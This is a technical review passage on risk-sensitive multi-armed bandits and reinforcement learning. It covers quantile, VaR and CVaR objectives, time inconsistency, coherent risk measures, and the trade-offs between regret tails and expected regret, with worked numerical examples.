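Other prompts led to the opposite failure. When asked for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, GPT-4 never abandoned the best button, but it kept pressing all five about equally often. The only combination of model and prompt that avoided both failures was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results and an instruction to reason step by step. In a follow-up with 200 presses and 40 runs, 3% of runs with this prompt abandoned the best button, compared with 12% when the full history replaced the summary.

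These models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, so their failure rates are of historical interest. The researchers' method of counting runs that have stopped trying the best arm can be used for any bandit policy and detects permanent failures before they lower the average much.

### Why a quantile of the return is hard to optimise

A learner can know the return distribution of every action and still not know how to get the best quantile. Suppose an investor first receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 12 with equal probability. The investor wants to maximise the 30th percentile of the total.

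| Plan for the second step | Possible totals | 30th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 4 | 4 (50%), 14 (50%) | 4 |
| Always gamble | 0, 10, 12, 22 (25% each) | 10 |
| Gamble after 0, take the sure 4 after 10 | 0 (25%), 12 (25%), 14 (50%) | 12 |
| Take the sure 4 after 0, gamble after 10 | 4 (50%), 10 (25%), 22 (25%) | 4 |

The best plan depends on the first payment, even though the second choice has the same options either way. Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and stores one best action for each state. If the state leaves out past rewards, the stored action is the same after a first payment of 0 as after 10, so the method cannot find the best plan.

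Applying the 30th percentile separately at each step does even worse. At the second step, the 30th percentile is 4 for the sure payment and 0 for the gamble, so the investor always takes the sure 4, and the 30th percentile of the total is only 4. Under the best plan, every run with a good start ends at 14, so the worst 30% of all runs are the worst 60% of those with a bad start. After a bad start, the investor should therefore compare the *60th* percentiles, which are 12 for the gamble and 4 for the sure payment.

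This problem is called *time inconsistency*. Someone who keeps the same risk level at every step will abandon the plan that was best at the start. Expected return avoids the problem because past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they don't change which one is best.

### Adding past rewards to the state

In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) optimise a *static* risk measure, which applies once to the return of the whole episode. Their method covers *spectral* risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles that never give a better outcome more weight than a worse one. Examples include CVaR and half the mean plus half the CVaR.

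The method builds on a formula for CVaR by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − Z, 0)] / α }.

For a fixed b, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below b. This is an ordinary expected-value problem if the state includes the reward collected so far and the discount that applies to future rewards. Other spectral measures replace the single shortfall with a function h that combines shortfalls below many thresholds. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

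1. Build h from the quantiles of the current policy's return.
2. Find the policy that maximises the expected value of h(return), using the larger state.

Moghimi and Ku prove that the quantity the algorithm maximises never decreases between rounds and is a lower bound on the true objective. They do not prove that the algorithm reaches the best possible policy.

Moghimi and Ku also show how the right risk level changes during an episode. In one example, the risk measure starts as 0.7 times the average of the worst 40% of returns plus 0.3 times the average of the worst 80%. The process then enters the first branch with probability 60% or the second with probability 40%. Of the worst 40% of returns, 30 percentage points come from the first branch and 10 from the second. The 40% level therefore becomes the worst half of returns in the first branch (30 out of 60) and the worst quarter in the second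 (10 out of 40). The 80% level and the two weights also change. These levels explain an optimal policy after the algorithm has found it, but Moghimi and Ku warn against relying on them to find one.

In a simulated trading task, they compared their method with one that applies CVaR separately at each step. With α = 0.5, their method achieved a CVaR of 0.27, against 0.14 for the step-by-step method. With α = 0.2, the step-by-step method had a slightly better CVaR (−0.17 against −0.21), but the difference was within the variation between training runs. The step-by-step method also had a lower mean return (0.40 against 0.56).

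The results were less clear on a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in wind:

| Training objective | Mean return | CVaR of return, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (standard quantile algorithm) | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Mean (new method) | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 (new method) | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR (new method) | 31.7 | −2.9 |

Training directly for CVaR gave a worse CVaR than training for the mean with the same method, and the mixed objective did best. Moghimi and Ku suggest that a learner focused on the worst returns ignores useful information from good episodes. But the CVaR figures had standard deviations of about 15 to 23 across training runs, so chance could explain much of this pattern.

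### Smoothing the quantile

A quantile (VaR) is harder to learn than CVaR because it can jump after a tiny change in probabilities. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, replace it with an average of the quantiles just below the target level:

(1/β) ∫ VaR_u(Z) du, for u from α − β to α.

If β = α, this is CVaR, and as β approaches zero it approaches VaR. UCB-BQRL sets β = α / ln(e + t) in episode t, so it starts with CVaR and gradually moves towards VaR. Like UCB, it is optimistic, and it plans for the most favourable transition probabilities that are still plausible given the data.

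They prove that regret, here the total shortfall in the true quantile, grows roughly like the square root of the number of episodes, plus additional regret while β is still too large. The threshold for β is ρ, the smallest value across policies of α minus the probability of a return strictly below the policy's VaR. Once β is below ρ, the smoothed quantile equals the true one for every policy. In the investor's problem, ρ is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and β falls below this after about 400 episodes. If ρ were 0.01, it would take about 10 trillion episodes. They also prove that some dependence on ρ is unavoidable, since every learning algorithm has regret at least proportional to 1/ρ on some problems.

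Computing the quantile can be hard even when the probabilities are known and there are no decisions to make. With two possible rewards at each of 30 steps, the total can take more than a billion values, and finding a quantile may require counting how many fall below a threshold. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that the general problem is PP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of counting problems for which no fast method is known. Their exact planner stores every return distribution a policy could achieve from each state, and the number of these distributions can grow exponentially.

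The experiment therefore used an approximate planner. In it, a seller has ten periods to accept an offer for an asset. The first offer is always 5, and each rejection brings a new offer, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. Rewards are rescaled so that the highest offer is worth 1. Over 2,000 episodes, the median returns of UCB-BQRL's policies fell short of a reference value by a total of 1.15. The total was 9.13 for UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that maximises expected return. For the 90th percentile, the shortfalls were 0.79 for UCB-BQRL and 2.79 for UCBVI. The version of UCB-BQRL trained on the 10th percentile was compared with UCBVI mainly on expected return, where its regret was 229 and UCBVI's was 15.7.

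The approximate planner applies the same quantile level at every state, so it is time-inconsistent, unlike the exact planner. With the true probabilities and a target of the 10th percentile, it rejects a first offer of 13 or less, the same threshold that Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues report for their learned policy. The 10th percentile of the approximate planner's sale price is 13, but a seller who rejected every offer below 19 until the final period would have a 10th percentile of 19, since the chance that all nine new offers are below 19 is only 8.5%. The reported shortfalls are measured against a value that also comes from an approximate search, so a small shortfall does not show that a policy is close to the best possible.

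## What VaR and CVaR reveal and what they miss

A policy can look safe under one risk measure and dangerous under another, even when both are applied to the same distribution. The usual measures are VaR and CVaR, and most arguments for and against them come from finance. Both also have a weakness that appears only as the horizon of a bandit problem grows.

### Strengths and faults of VaR

VaR is easy to explain, for example as "regret is at most 50 in 95% of trials." It exists for every distribution, even when the mean loss is infinite, and outliers barely affect it. Suppose a typing error in the results of 1,000 simulated runs changes the largest regret from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The estimated VaR at α = 0.05 stays the same, while the estimated CVaR, which averages the 50 largest regrets, rises by 999,000/50, or about 20,000.

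But the estimated VaR would also stay the same if the million were real. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) calls this a serious deficiency and notes that, ironically, it also makes VaR more robust than the alternatives. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the *minimum* loss in the worst share α of cases. They find it strange to ask for the minimum, and argue that it is more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases, which is CVaR.

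VaR can also penalise diversification. Suppose a loan of £100 earns £5 with probability 97% and loses the full £100 with probability 3%. A lender with £100 can make one such loan or put £50 into each of two independent loans on the same terms.

| | One loan of £100 | Two loans of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Chance of losing everything | 3% | 0.09% |
| Chance of at least one default | 3% | 5.9% |
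| 5th percentile of profit (VaR) | 5 | −47.5 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | −58.0 | −48.4 |

Splitting the money makes a total loss much less likely, but the 5th percentile gets much worse because the chance of at least one default rises above 5%. The same can happen with bandits. If each trial has a 3% chance of going badly wrong, a hospital that divides its patients between two independent trials can have a worse 95th percentile of total regret than one that runs a single large trial.

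### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet, and called measures that meet them *coherent*. Let ρ(X) be the risk of a random profit X, with larger numbers meaning more risk. (For VaR and CVaR of profits, this means reversing the sign.) The conditions, as Acerbi and Tasche state them, are:

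- **Monotonicity.** If X is never negative, ρ(X) ≤ 0.
- **Sub-additivity.** ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two positions never creates extra risk.
- **Positive homogeneity.** ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for h > 0, so doubling a position doubles its risk.
- **Translation invariance.** ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) − a, so adding a sure profit of a lowers the risk by a.

VaR fails only one of the coherence axioms, sub-additivity, which requires that the combined risk ρ of two positions be no greater than the sum of their separate risks. For example, two £100 loans each have a ρ of −5 under VaR, but together they have a ρ of 95, which is more than the sum of −10. Under CVaR, each loan has a ρ of 58 and the two together have a ρ of about 97, which is less than the sum of 116.

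Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that CVaR is always sub-additive. They take n equally likely scenarios and select the w in which the combined profit X + Y is lowest. X's total over those scenarios is at least the total of its own w lowest outcomes, and the same is true of Y. The w lowest outcomes of X + Y therefore total at least as much as the w lowest outcomes of X plus the w lowest outcomes of Y.

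CVaR also changes smoothly with α, as Acerbi and Tasche prove. For the single loan, raising α from 3% to 3.1% moves the VaR of profit from −100 to 5, but the CVaR only from −100 to −96.6.

However, a risk measure can be coherent without being cautious. Expected profit with its sign reversed meets all four conditions, so replacing expected regret requires a reason beyond coherence.

### What CVaR costs

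CVaR requires the bad tail to have a finite mean. Regret always meets this condition because it cannot exceed the largest gap times T, but rewards may not. CVaR is also sensitive to outliers. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) describes an earlier proof that no spectral measure (a weighted average of quantiles, such as CVaR) can be both sub-additive and robust, so removing this sensitivity within that class means giving up sub-additivity.

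The same paper proves that the mean is the only spectral measure that is *elicitable*, meaning that some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the measure's true value. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and a rule that penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates works for a quantile. CVaR has no such rule, so we cannot rank two forecasts of it simply by scoring each against later outcomes.

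*Expectiles*, which resemble means but weight errors on one side more heavily, can be coherent and elicitable. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* calls them less intuitive and warns that they can fail to detect concentrations of risk. It recommends CVaR in practice and says careful work can reduce the difficulty of estimating it and testing its forecasts.

CVaR also does not show how losses are spread within the worst share α. At α = 0.05, a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 both have an average loss of 100 in the worst 5% of cases. Someone who could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one needs a smaller α or a different measure.

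### Why a fixed level misses the tail at long horizons

The distribution of regret in a bandit problem changes with the horizon, whereas in finance the distribution is usually given. Two results from Fan and Glynn imply that neither VaR nor CVaR at a fixed level captures how the tail of the regret distribution changes.

For an optimized policy on a fixed problem, E[R(T)] / ln T converges by definition to the Lai–Robbins constant C = Σᵢ Δᵢ / d(μᵢ, μ⋆). Fan and Glynn prove that R(T) / ln T also converges to C *in probability*, so for any ε > 0, the share of runs with regret outside the range from (C − ε) ln T to (C + ε) ln T shrinks to zero as T grows.

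The result for VaR follows directly. Once fewer than a share α of runs have regret above (C + ε) ln T, the VaR at level α cannot be higher than that. Once fewer than a share 1 − α have regret below (C − ε) ln T, it cannot be lower than that. Since ε can be as small as we like,

VaR_α(R(T)) / ln T → C for every fixed α between 0 and 1.

CVaR takes one more step, because it averages over runs that VaR ignores. Let b = C ln T. The average amount by which regret exceeds b is

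E[max(R − b, 0)] = (E[R] − b) + E[max(b − R, 0)].

The first term on the right grows more slowly than ln T because E[R] / ln T converges to C. The second does too, because regret can fall short of b by at most b, and it rarely falls short by more than a small fraction of b. CVaR exceeds b by at most 1/α times the left-hand side, and it is never below E[R]. Hence

CVaR_α(R(T)) / ln T → C for every fixed α between 0 and 1.

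At α = 0.05, CVaR multiplies the contribution of bad runs by at most 20, so a contribution that is negligible compared with ln T remains negligible.

Regret still has a heavy tail. Fan and Glynn prove that for many classes of continuous rewards, including Gaussian rewards with known variance, an optimized policy's regret exceeds x with probability roughly 1/x. If this probability shrinks roughly like x^(−k), the policy's *tail exponent* is k, so the exponent here is 1. The tail must be slightly lighter than 1/x, because a tail of exactly 1/x from x = ln T up to x of order T would add about ln T to expected regret, pushing it above the Lai–Robbins value that an optimized policy attains. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the power of x but allows an extra factor that changes more slowly than any power.

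At long horizons, VaR and CVaR at a fixed level rank policies by typical regret, so they can favour a policy with a heavier regret tail. For example, UCB with Gaussian rewards can be run as if the variance were twice its true value. Fan and Glynn's results imply that this makes the tail lighter, raising its exponent from 1 to 2, but doubles regret both on average and in typical runs. At any fixed α, the version that uses the true variance therefore has lower VaR and CVaR once the horizon is long enough, despite its heavier tail.

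### Measures that register the tail

One remedy is to lower the level α as the horizon T grows, for example by setting α = T^(−a) with a between 0 and 1. If regret exceeds x with probability roughly 1/x, VaR is the x at which 1/x = T^(−a), which is roughly T^a. With a million pulls and a = 1/2, the level is 0.1% and VaR is of order 1,000. Typical regret at that horizon is about 55 for two Gaussian arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.5. CVaR at the same level grows at the same power of T, because it is at least VaR and at most E[R]/α. If a is greater than 1, VaR is close to the largest regret possible.

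Higher moments of regret also grow like powers of T. A regret of order T that occurs with probability of order 1/T adds only a constant to expected regret, but it adds a term of order T to expected squared regret. More generally, Fan and Glynn prove that E[R(T)^p] grows at least roughly like T^(p−1) for any p > 1.

The simplest option is to report a tail probability, such as the chance that more than half of the patients get the worse drug. This probability falls roughly as 1/T when the tail exponent is 1 and as 1/T² when the exponent is 2.

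Zero-or-one rewards give somewhat lighter tails. For KL-UCB in the drug trial, Fan and Glynn's results give a tail exponent of ln 0.4 / ln 0.5, or about 1.32, where 0.4 and 0.5 are the chances that a patient fails to recover on drug 1 and on drug 2. The VaR at level T^(−a) is roughly T^(a/1.32), and the tail makes only moments of order above about 1.32 grow like a power of T. The limits for fixed-level VaR and CVaR are unchanged.

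### Fixed levels at realistic horizons

The fixed-level result describes the limit of large T, and convergence to that limit can be very slow. For UCB with two Gaussian arms of variance 1, the central limit theorem gives a 95th percentile of regret that is 77% above the mean at T = 10,000 and 63% above it at T = 1,000,000. These figures are approximate, because Fan and Glynn found that the distribution was still somewhat skewed towards high regret after 2,000 pulls.

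Slow convergence can also make higher moments misleading. In simulations, Fan and Glynn compared versions of UCB and Thompson sampling tuned for different tail exponents. At any given horizon, the versions with lighter tails had a higher mean and a higher standard deviation. Choosing the policy with the lowest standard deviation would therefore have meant choosing the one with the heaviest tail. In theory, the ranking by standard deviation must eventually reverse for a tail exponent near 1, but at those horizons ordinary variation still affected the standard deviation more than rare failures did.

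Two imaginary policies show how the measures behave as the horizon T grows. In a trial with a gap of 0.1, policy D's regret in an ordinary run grows in proportion to ln T and is 40 for 10,000 patients. With probability 50/T, D instead gives every patient the wrong drug. Policy E never fails, but its regret is always 25% higher than D's in an ordinary run.

| Measure of regret | D, 10,000 patients | E, 10,000 patients | D, 1,000,000 patients | E, 1,000,000 patients |
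|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44.8 | 50 | 65 | 75 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| VaR, α = 0.001 | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| VaR, α = T^(−3/4) | 1,000 | 50 | 100,000 | 75 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 136 | 50 | 160 | 75 |
| Standard deviation | 68 | 0 | 707 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 472 | 50 | 99,010 | 75 |
| Spectral measure, weight 1/(2√u) | 108 | 50 | 767 | 75 |

VaR at α = 0.001 favours E in the shorter trial and D in the longer one, because D's failure rate falls from 0.5% to 0.005%, which is below α. But the regret from a failure rises from 1,000 to 100,000, so it is hard to see why the longer trial should count as safer.

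E has the lower CVaR at α = 0.05 at both horizons. D's failures add about 5 to its expected regret and about 5/0.05 = 100 to its CVaR, however long the trial is. D's advantage in ordinary runs does not outweigh this until about T = 10^40, so the limit has no practical importance for these two policies. But if D failed a tenth as often, its CVaR with 10,000 patients would be 49.6, already slightly below E's.

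### Mean-variance, entropic and spectral measures

The mean-variance criterion reflects D's failures because the variance of regret grows roughly in proportion to T. Fan and Glynn's simulations suggest that it can still rank policies wrongly at practical horizons.

Entropic risk, which for regret is (1/θ) ln E[exp(θR)], has the opposite problem to a fixed-level VaR, because it shows that a total failure is possible but reflects little of how likely it is. With θ fixed, the exponential grows so fast in T that a failure probability has almost no effect on the result if it falls only like a power of T. With a million patients, D's entropic risk is 99,010, close to the maximum regret of 100,000. If its failures were a million times rarer, its entropic risk would still be about 97,600.

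Tan and colleagues bound how much a spectral measure with bounded weights can change when the distribution changes. Combined with the argument for CVaR, this implies that every such measure of an optimized policy's regret also grows like C ln T. The measure in the table isn't limited to this growth rate because it gives the VaR at level u a weight of 1/(2√u), which rises without limit towards the worst runs. It is still coherent. It grows roughly like √T when the tail exponent is 1 and more slowly than any positive power of T when the exponent is 2, so it can distinguish the two.

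### Choosing a measure for an application

The choice depends on which loss matters, how often it is tolerable and how many runs there will be. Suppose doctors consider a trial a failure if more than half of its 10,000 patients get the worse drug, a regret above 500, and would accept one failure in 1,000 trials. They can check whether P(R > 500) is at most 0.001. This is the same as checking whether VaR at α = 0.001 is at most 500, but the probability is easier to explain and shows how far a policy is from the limit. If a regret of 1,000 would be much worse than one of 501, they also need the average regret in failed trials, which CVaR at a suitably small α takes into account.

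Policy D fails in 0.5% of trials with 10,000 patients, so a network that runs 1,000 independent trials would expect five failures, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. If the network cares only about total recoveries, it should still choose D for its lower mean. If a single failed trial would end the whole programme, and the network accepts a 5% chance of that, each trial's failure probability can be at most about 0.005%, which rules D out. A doctor who will run only one trial and can accept a 1% chance of failure could reasonably choose D.

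## What a lighter tail costs in expected regret

Policy E never fails, but its regret is 25% higher than policy D's in ordinary runs. Both policies are imaginary, but researchers have worked out how much a real policy's expected regret must rise to make failures rarer. The increase depends on how light the tail has to be and on whether the designer knows the horizon and the scale of the rewards.

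### Unknown horizon, unknown noise

A designer who knows the horizon T can get a lighter tail while keeping expected regret logarithmic. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári designed a policy that takes T as an input and keeps regret to order ln T with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Salomon and Audibert (2011) prove in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies* that no any-time policy can match this guarantee in general, though some can if the possible reward distributions are restricted enough. They also show that 1 − 1/T is the best probability any policy can achieve.

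Any-time policies do worse than policies designed for a fixed number of pulls because regret never decreases as a run continues. Suppose an any-time policy has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of accumulating a regret of several hundred in its first 1,000 pulls. If the run continues to 10,000 pulls, the chance of a regret that large is at least as high, because the policy makes the first 1,000 choices in the same way. A policy designed for 10,000 pulls can make those early choices more cautiously and lower the chance to about 1 in 10,000.

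*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) compares two versions of UCB with similar guarantees on expected regret. One uses the horizon and explores mostly at the start, while the other explores throughout. Using the horizon makes the early bonuses larger. If the bonus is √(2 ln t / N), an arm that has received 5 of the first 10 pulls gets 0.96. Replacing t with a horizon of 10,000 doubles this to 1.92, so a few bad rewards are less likely to make the policy abandon the best arm.

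Knowing the horizon T mainly prevents moderately high regret. If a policy's expected regret is logarithmic on every problem, the probability of regret proportional to T still falls only polynomially in T.

A designer may also not know how noisy the rewards are. Ashutosh, Nair, Kagrecha and Jagannathan (2021), in *Bandit Algorithms: Letting Go of Logarithmic Regret for Statistical Robustness*, showed that no policy that is consistent at every noise level can have logarithmic expected regret. Their policy, R-UCB, replaces ln t in the bonus with a function that grows slightly faster, such as (ln t)². Its expected regret is then of the same order as that function for any light-tailed rewards, however noisy. They analysed expected regret but not the tail.

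### Exploring 1 + b times as much

Fan and Glynn keep expected regret logarithmic but multiply the amount of exploration by a constant. In KL-UCB's score, they replace the limit of ln t with a larger one:

N · d(p, q) ≤ (1 + b) ln t

for some b > 0, apart from a small extra term. With Gaussian rewards, this makes the bonus √(1 + b) times as wide and gives inferior arms 1 + b times as many pulls. The tail exponent rises from 1 to 1 + b. Where KL-UCB already has a lighter tail, its exponent is also multiplied by 1 + b. In the drug trial, b = 1 raises the exponent from 1.32 to 2.64 and the long-run figure for expected regret from 45 to 90.

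Fan and Glynn prove that if a policy's probability of linear regret falls like T^−(1+b) on every problem in a class, its expected regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins bound. The reasoning is the same as for the original bound, except that the probability of a wrong conclusion can now be only about T^−(1+b), and evidence that strong takes 1 + b times as many patients.

For two Gaussian arms with variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 pulls, adding a little exploration by setting b = 0.1 raises expected regret from 37 to about 40.7. Ignoring constants, it cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. Because a failed run has a regret of at most 5,000, making failures rarer saves only about 0.3 in expected regret. The extra exploration is therefore worthwhile only to someone who weights regret from a failed run at least 12 times as heavily as other regret.

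Protection against wrong assumptions is a stronger reason to accept higher expected regret. With Gaussian rewards and b = 0, Fan and Glynn's results give a tail exponent equal to the assumed variance divided by the true one. If a designer assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 1.5, the exponent falls from 1 to 2/3, and expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as T^(1/3). Setting b = 1 raises the exponent to 4/3 and makes expected regret logarithmic again.

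Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider rewards that each depend partly on the arm's previous reward. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive rewards, the exponent is at most 1/3 even if the designer specifies the variance correctly, and b must be at least 2 to bring it back to 1.

### Tails that shrink exponentially

For any fixed b, the chance of failure still falls only as a power of T. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) set a much stricter standard, calling a policy *light-tailed* if its chance of linear regret falls at least as fast as exp(−cT^k) for some constants c, k > 0.

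They prove that no consistent policy is light-tailed. When arm 1 is worse, a consistent policy pulls it only n times, where n grows more slowly than any positive power of T. In another problem where arm 1 is the best, its first n rewards may look just as bad, and the policy will then abandon it there too. The chance of this falls exponentially in n, but n grows too slowly for it to fall exponentially in a power of T.

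A light tail is compatible with good *worst-case* performance, however. Worst-case expected regret is the highest expected regret on any problem with a given horizon. Its lowest possible order is √T, because arms with a gap of about 1/√T are too similar to tell apart in T pulls. Simchi-Levi and colleagues achieve this order, up to logarithmic factors, together with a light tail by changing the bonus:

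- **Standard bonus:** σ √(η ln T / n)
- **New bonus:** σ √(η T ln T) / n

Here n is the number of pulls of the arm, σ describes the noise and η is a tuning parameter. The new bonus is √(T/n) times as wide as the standard one, so it is much wider early in the run but shrinks faster.

It is easiest to see why this works in *successive elimination*, a policy that pulls all remaining arms equally often. It drops an arm when the arm's average plus its bonus is below another arm's average minus its bonus. With two arms, this happens when the difference between their total rewards exceeds 2n times the bonus. For T = 10,000 and σ = η = 1, the standard bonus requires a lead of only 19 after 10 pulls of each arm, so a short unlucky streak can eliminate the best arm. With the new bonus, n cancels, and the required lead is always

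L = 2σ √(η T ln T),

or about 607.

On average, the best arm's lead grows by Δ with each pair of pulls. For Gaussian rewards, the chance that the best arm ever falls behind by L is at most exp(−ΔL/σ²), by a standard random-walk bound. When the gap Δ is 0.5, the bound is exp(−303).

Expected regret rises because the policy also keeps pulling the inferior arm until it is behind by L. This takes about L/Δ pulls of each arm, so regret is about L whatever the gap Δ, provided the run is long enough. In the example, regret is about 607, compared with a Lai–Robbins value of 37. The policy does not achieve low regret on easy problems, which is why it is not consistent.

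A smaller η makes the trade more attractive at this horizon. With η = 0.01, L is 61 and the chance of eliminating the best arm is still at most exp(−30). But L grows roughly like √T, reaching 743 at a million pulls, where the Lai–Robbins value is 55.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that the chance of their policy's regret exceeding a threshold of order T^a, for any a above 1/2, falls like exp(−T^(a−1/2)), up to constants in the exponent. No policy with worst-case regret of order √T can do better in general. Underestimating the noise changes the constants but not the growth rates.

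With K arms, the chance of regret above x is roughly exp(−x/√(KT)). The conference version of the paper, *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning*, had a weaker bound with K in place of √K and left the improvement to √K as an open question.

The new bonus also works without a known horizon if the current time t replaces T, but only in UCB. Successive elimination never brings back an arm it has dropped, so an early mistake caused by a narrow bonus is permanent.

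These bounds often give no useful numerical guarantee. For two arms, T = 10,000, a gap of 0.5 and σ = η = 1, the explicit probability bound for K arms exceeds 1 even at the largest possible regret. The random-walk calculation shows that the actual probability of failure can be tiny even when the bound is above 1.

### Simulations of the new bonus

Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested the new bonus with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and a horizon of 500, using 5,000 runs for each setting. The first test had two arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8, so always pulling the better arm would give an average total reward of 400. Under standard UCB, successive elimination and Thompson sampling, a noticeable share of runs had totals near 100, about what a run earns by pulling the worse arm almost every time. Such runs almost disappeared with the new bonus.

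With the right tuning, the new bonus did not worsen the average either. The number κ = σ√η scales the bonus. The best average for standard UCB was 390.2, at κ = 0.8, and the best reported for UCB with the new bonus was 393.3, at κ = 0.1.

The second test had four arms, with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows average total reward.

| Policy | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
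| Successive elimination, standard bonus | 293 | 312 | 352 | 317 |
| UCB, standard bonus | 339 | 349 | 360 | 369 |
| Thompson sampling | 341 | 350 | 360 | 365 |
| Successive elimination, new bonus | 362 | 334 | 284 | 252 |
| UCB, new bonus | 371 | 361 | 339 | 310 |
| UCB, new bonus, any-time | 369 | 360 | 336 | 306 |

The new bonus needs a small κ to work well. At κ = 0.8, successive elimination with the new bonus had an average regret of 252, barely more than the 250 that pulling all four arms equally often would give. In theory, κ does not affect the growth rate of regret, but in a run of 500 pulls it determined whether the policy performed well or learned almost nothing.

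The comparison of tails is also somewhat unfair to the standard policies. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the usual UCB bonus corresponds to κ = √2, or about 1.41, and all the values tested were lower. Even κ = 0.8 gives the bonus a designer would choose for a variance of 0.32. Fan and Glynn's result on wrong assumptions then implies a tail exponent of about 0.32 for UCB instead of 1. Some of the failures therefore come from too little exploration, not from the shape of the standard bonus. Tuning each policy to the same average reward and then counting failed runs would be a better test.

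### The full trade-off

The new bonus gives up consistency entirely, but intermediate options exist. Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2023) describe a policy by two exponents, u and v. Its worst-case expected regret is of order T^u, with u at least 1/2 and below 1. Its expected regret on any fixed problem is of order T^v, with v between 0 and u. A consistent policy has v = 0.

The table gives the lowest possible logarithm of the probability that regret exceeds x, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The entries are negative because probabilities are below 1, and a more negative entry means a lighter tail.

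| | Horizon known | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst problem, x above T^u | −min(x / T^(1−u), T^v) | −min(x / T^(1−u), x^v) |
| Fixed problem, x above T^v | −T^v | −x^v |

On a fixed problem, knowing the horizon matters most when x is well below T. If v = 1/4 and T is 100 million, the logarithm of the probability of a regret above one million is about −100 when the horizon is known and −32 when it is not. For a regret proportional to T, the logarithm has the same order in both cases. On the worst problem, knowing the horizon doesn't change the order if v = u, because x / T^(1−u) is then always the smaller term.

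The lower bound behind the second row compares a problem where one arm is the best with a second problem where the same arm is worse than the other. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that the chance of a large regret on the first problem is at least about exp(−C · E), where E is the policy's expected regret on the second and C is a constant that depends on the two problems. A policy that tries the arm more often when it is bad has a higher E, but is less likely to abandon the arm when it is good. Doubling E can at best square the chance of a large regret, which is a large improvement when that chance is already small.

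Their policies achieve every combination in the table. For a known horizon, the bonus is the smaller of two terms, one proportional to √(T^v / n) and the other to T^u / n. The first applies until an arm's pull count n reaches about T^(2u−v), and the second applies after that. With u = 1/2, v = 1/4 and T = 10,000, the switch happens at about 1,000 pulls. The any-time version replaces T with t.

These growth rates are a poor guide to regret in shorter runs. At T = 10,000, T^(1/4) is 10 and ln T is 9.2, so regrets of these two orders could be almost the same, or differ widely because of their constants. The table shows how regret grows as runs get longer, but someone planning one trial of 10,000 patients would still need to simulate it.

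### Exploring without knowing the scale of the rewards

Most of these policies need some information about the rewards, such as their variance or a range for their means. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, introduce an any-time policy, EL-F, that needs neither. It has a simple rule based on a slowly growing function g:

- If any arm has fewer than g(t) pulls at time t, pull such an arm.
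- Otherwise, pull the arm with the highest score.

An arm's score is the highest weighted average of its past rewards, where a fixed parameter, the *radius*, limits how uneven the weights can be. With a radius of 0, the score is the ordinary average.

The forced pulls are essential. Suppose arm 1 pays 20 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 2, while arm 2 always pays 1. In 90% of runs, the first pull of arm 1 gives 0. Reweighting a single 0 cannot raise the arm's score above 0, so a policy that relied on scores alone would never try arm 1 again.

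If g grows faster than ln t, Gupta and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed rewards

E[R(T)] ≤ g(T) · Σᵢ Δᵢ + C,

where C depends on the problem but not on T. Beyond the cost of the forced pulls, the regret tail falls faster than any power of x. For two Gaussian arms with the same variance σ², and a slowly growing g such as (ln t)², they also find the exact rate. For any c between 0 and Δ,

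ln P(R(T) > cT) / g(T) → −Δ² / (2σ²).

In a failed run of this kind, the best arm's rewards average about Δ below its true mean over roughly g(T) pulls. No policy that meets the same bound on expected regret in every two-armed Gaussian problem can make such runs rarer, at this level of precision.

For example, let g(t) = (ln t)², T = 10,000 and σ = 1, with a gap of 0.5. Then g(T) is about 85, and the forced pulls add about 42 to regret, compared with 37 for the Lai–Robbins value. Going by the limit, the failure probability would be near exp(−10.6), or 1 in 40,000, compared with order 1 in 10,000 for an optimized policy. Both probabilities leave out factors that could easily be larger than the difference between them. The difference is much clearer at a million pulls, where the forced pulls add 95 to regret, compared with a Lai–Robbins value of 55, and the failure probability is near 4 × 10⁻¹¹,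 compared with 10⁻⁶ for an optimized policy.

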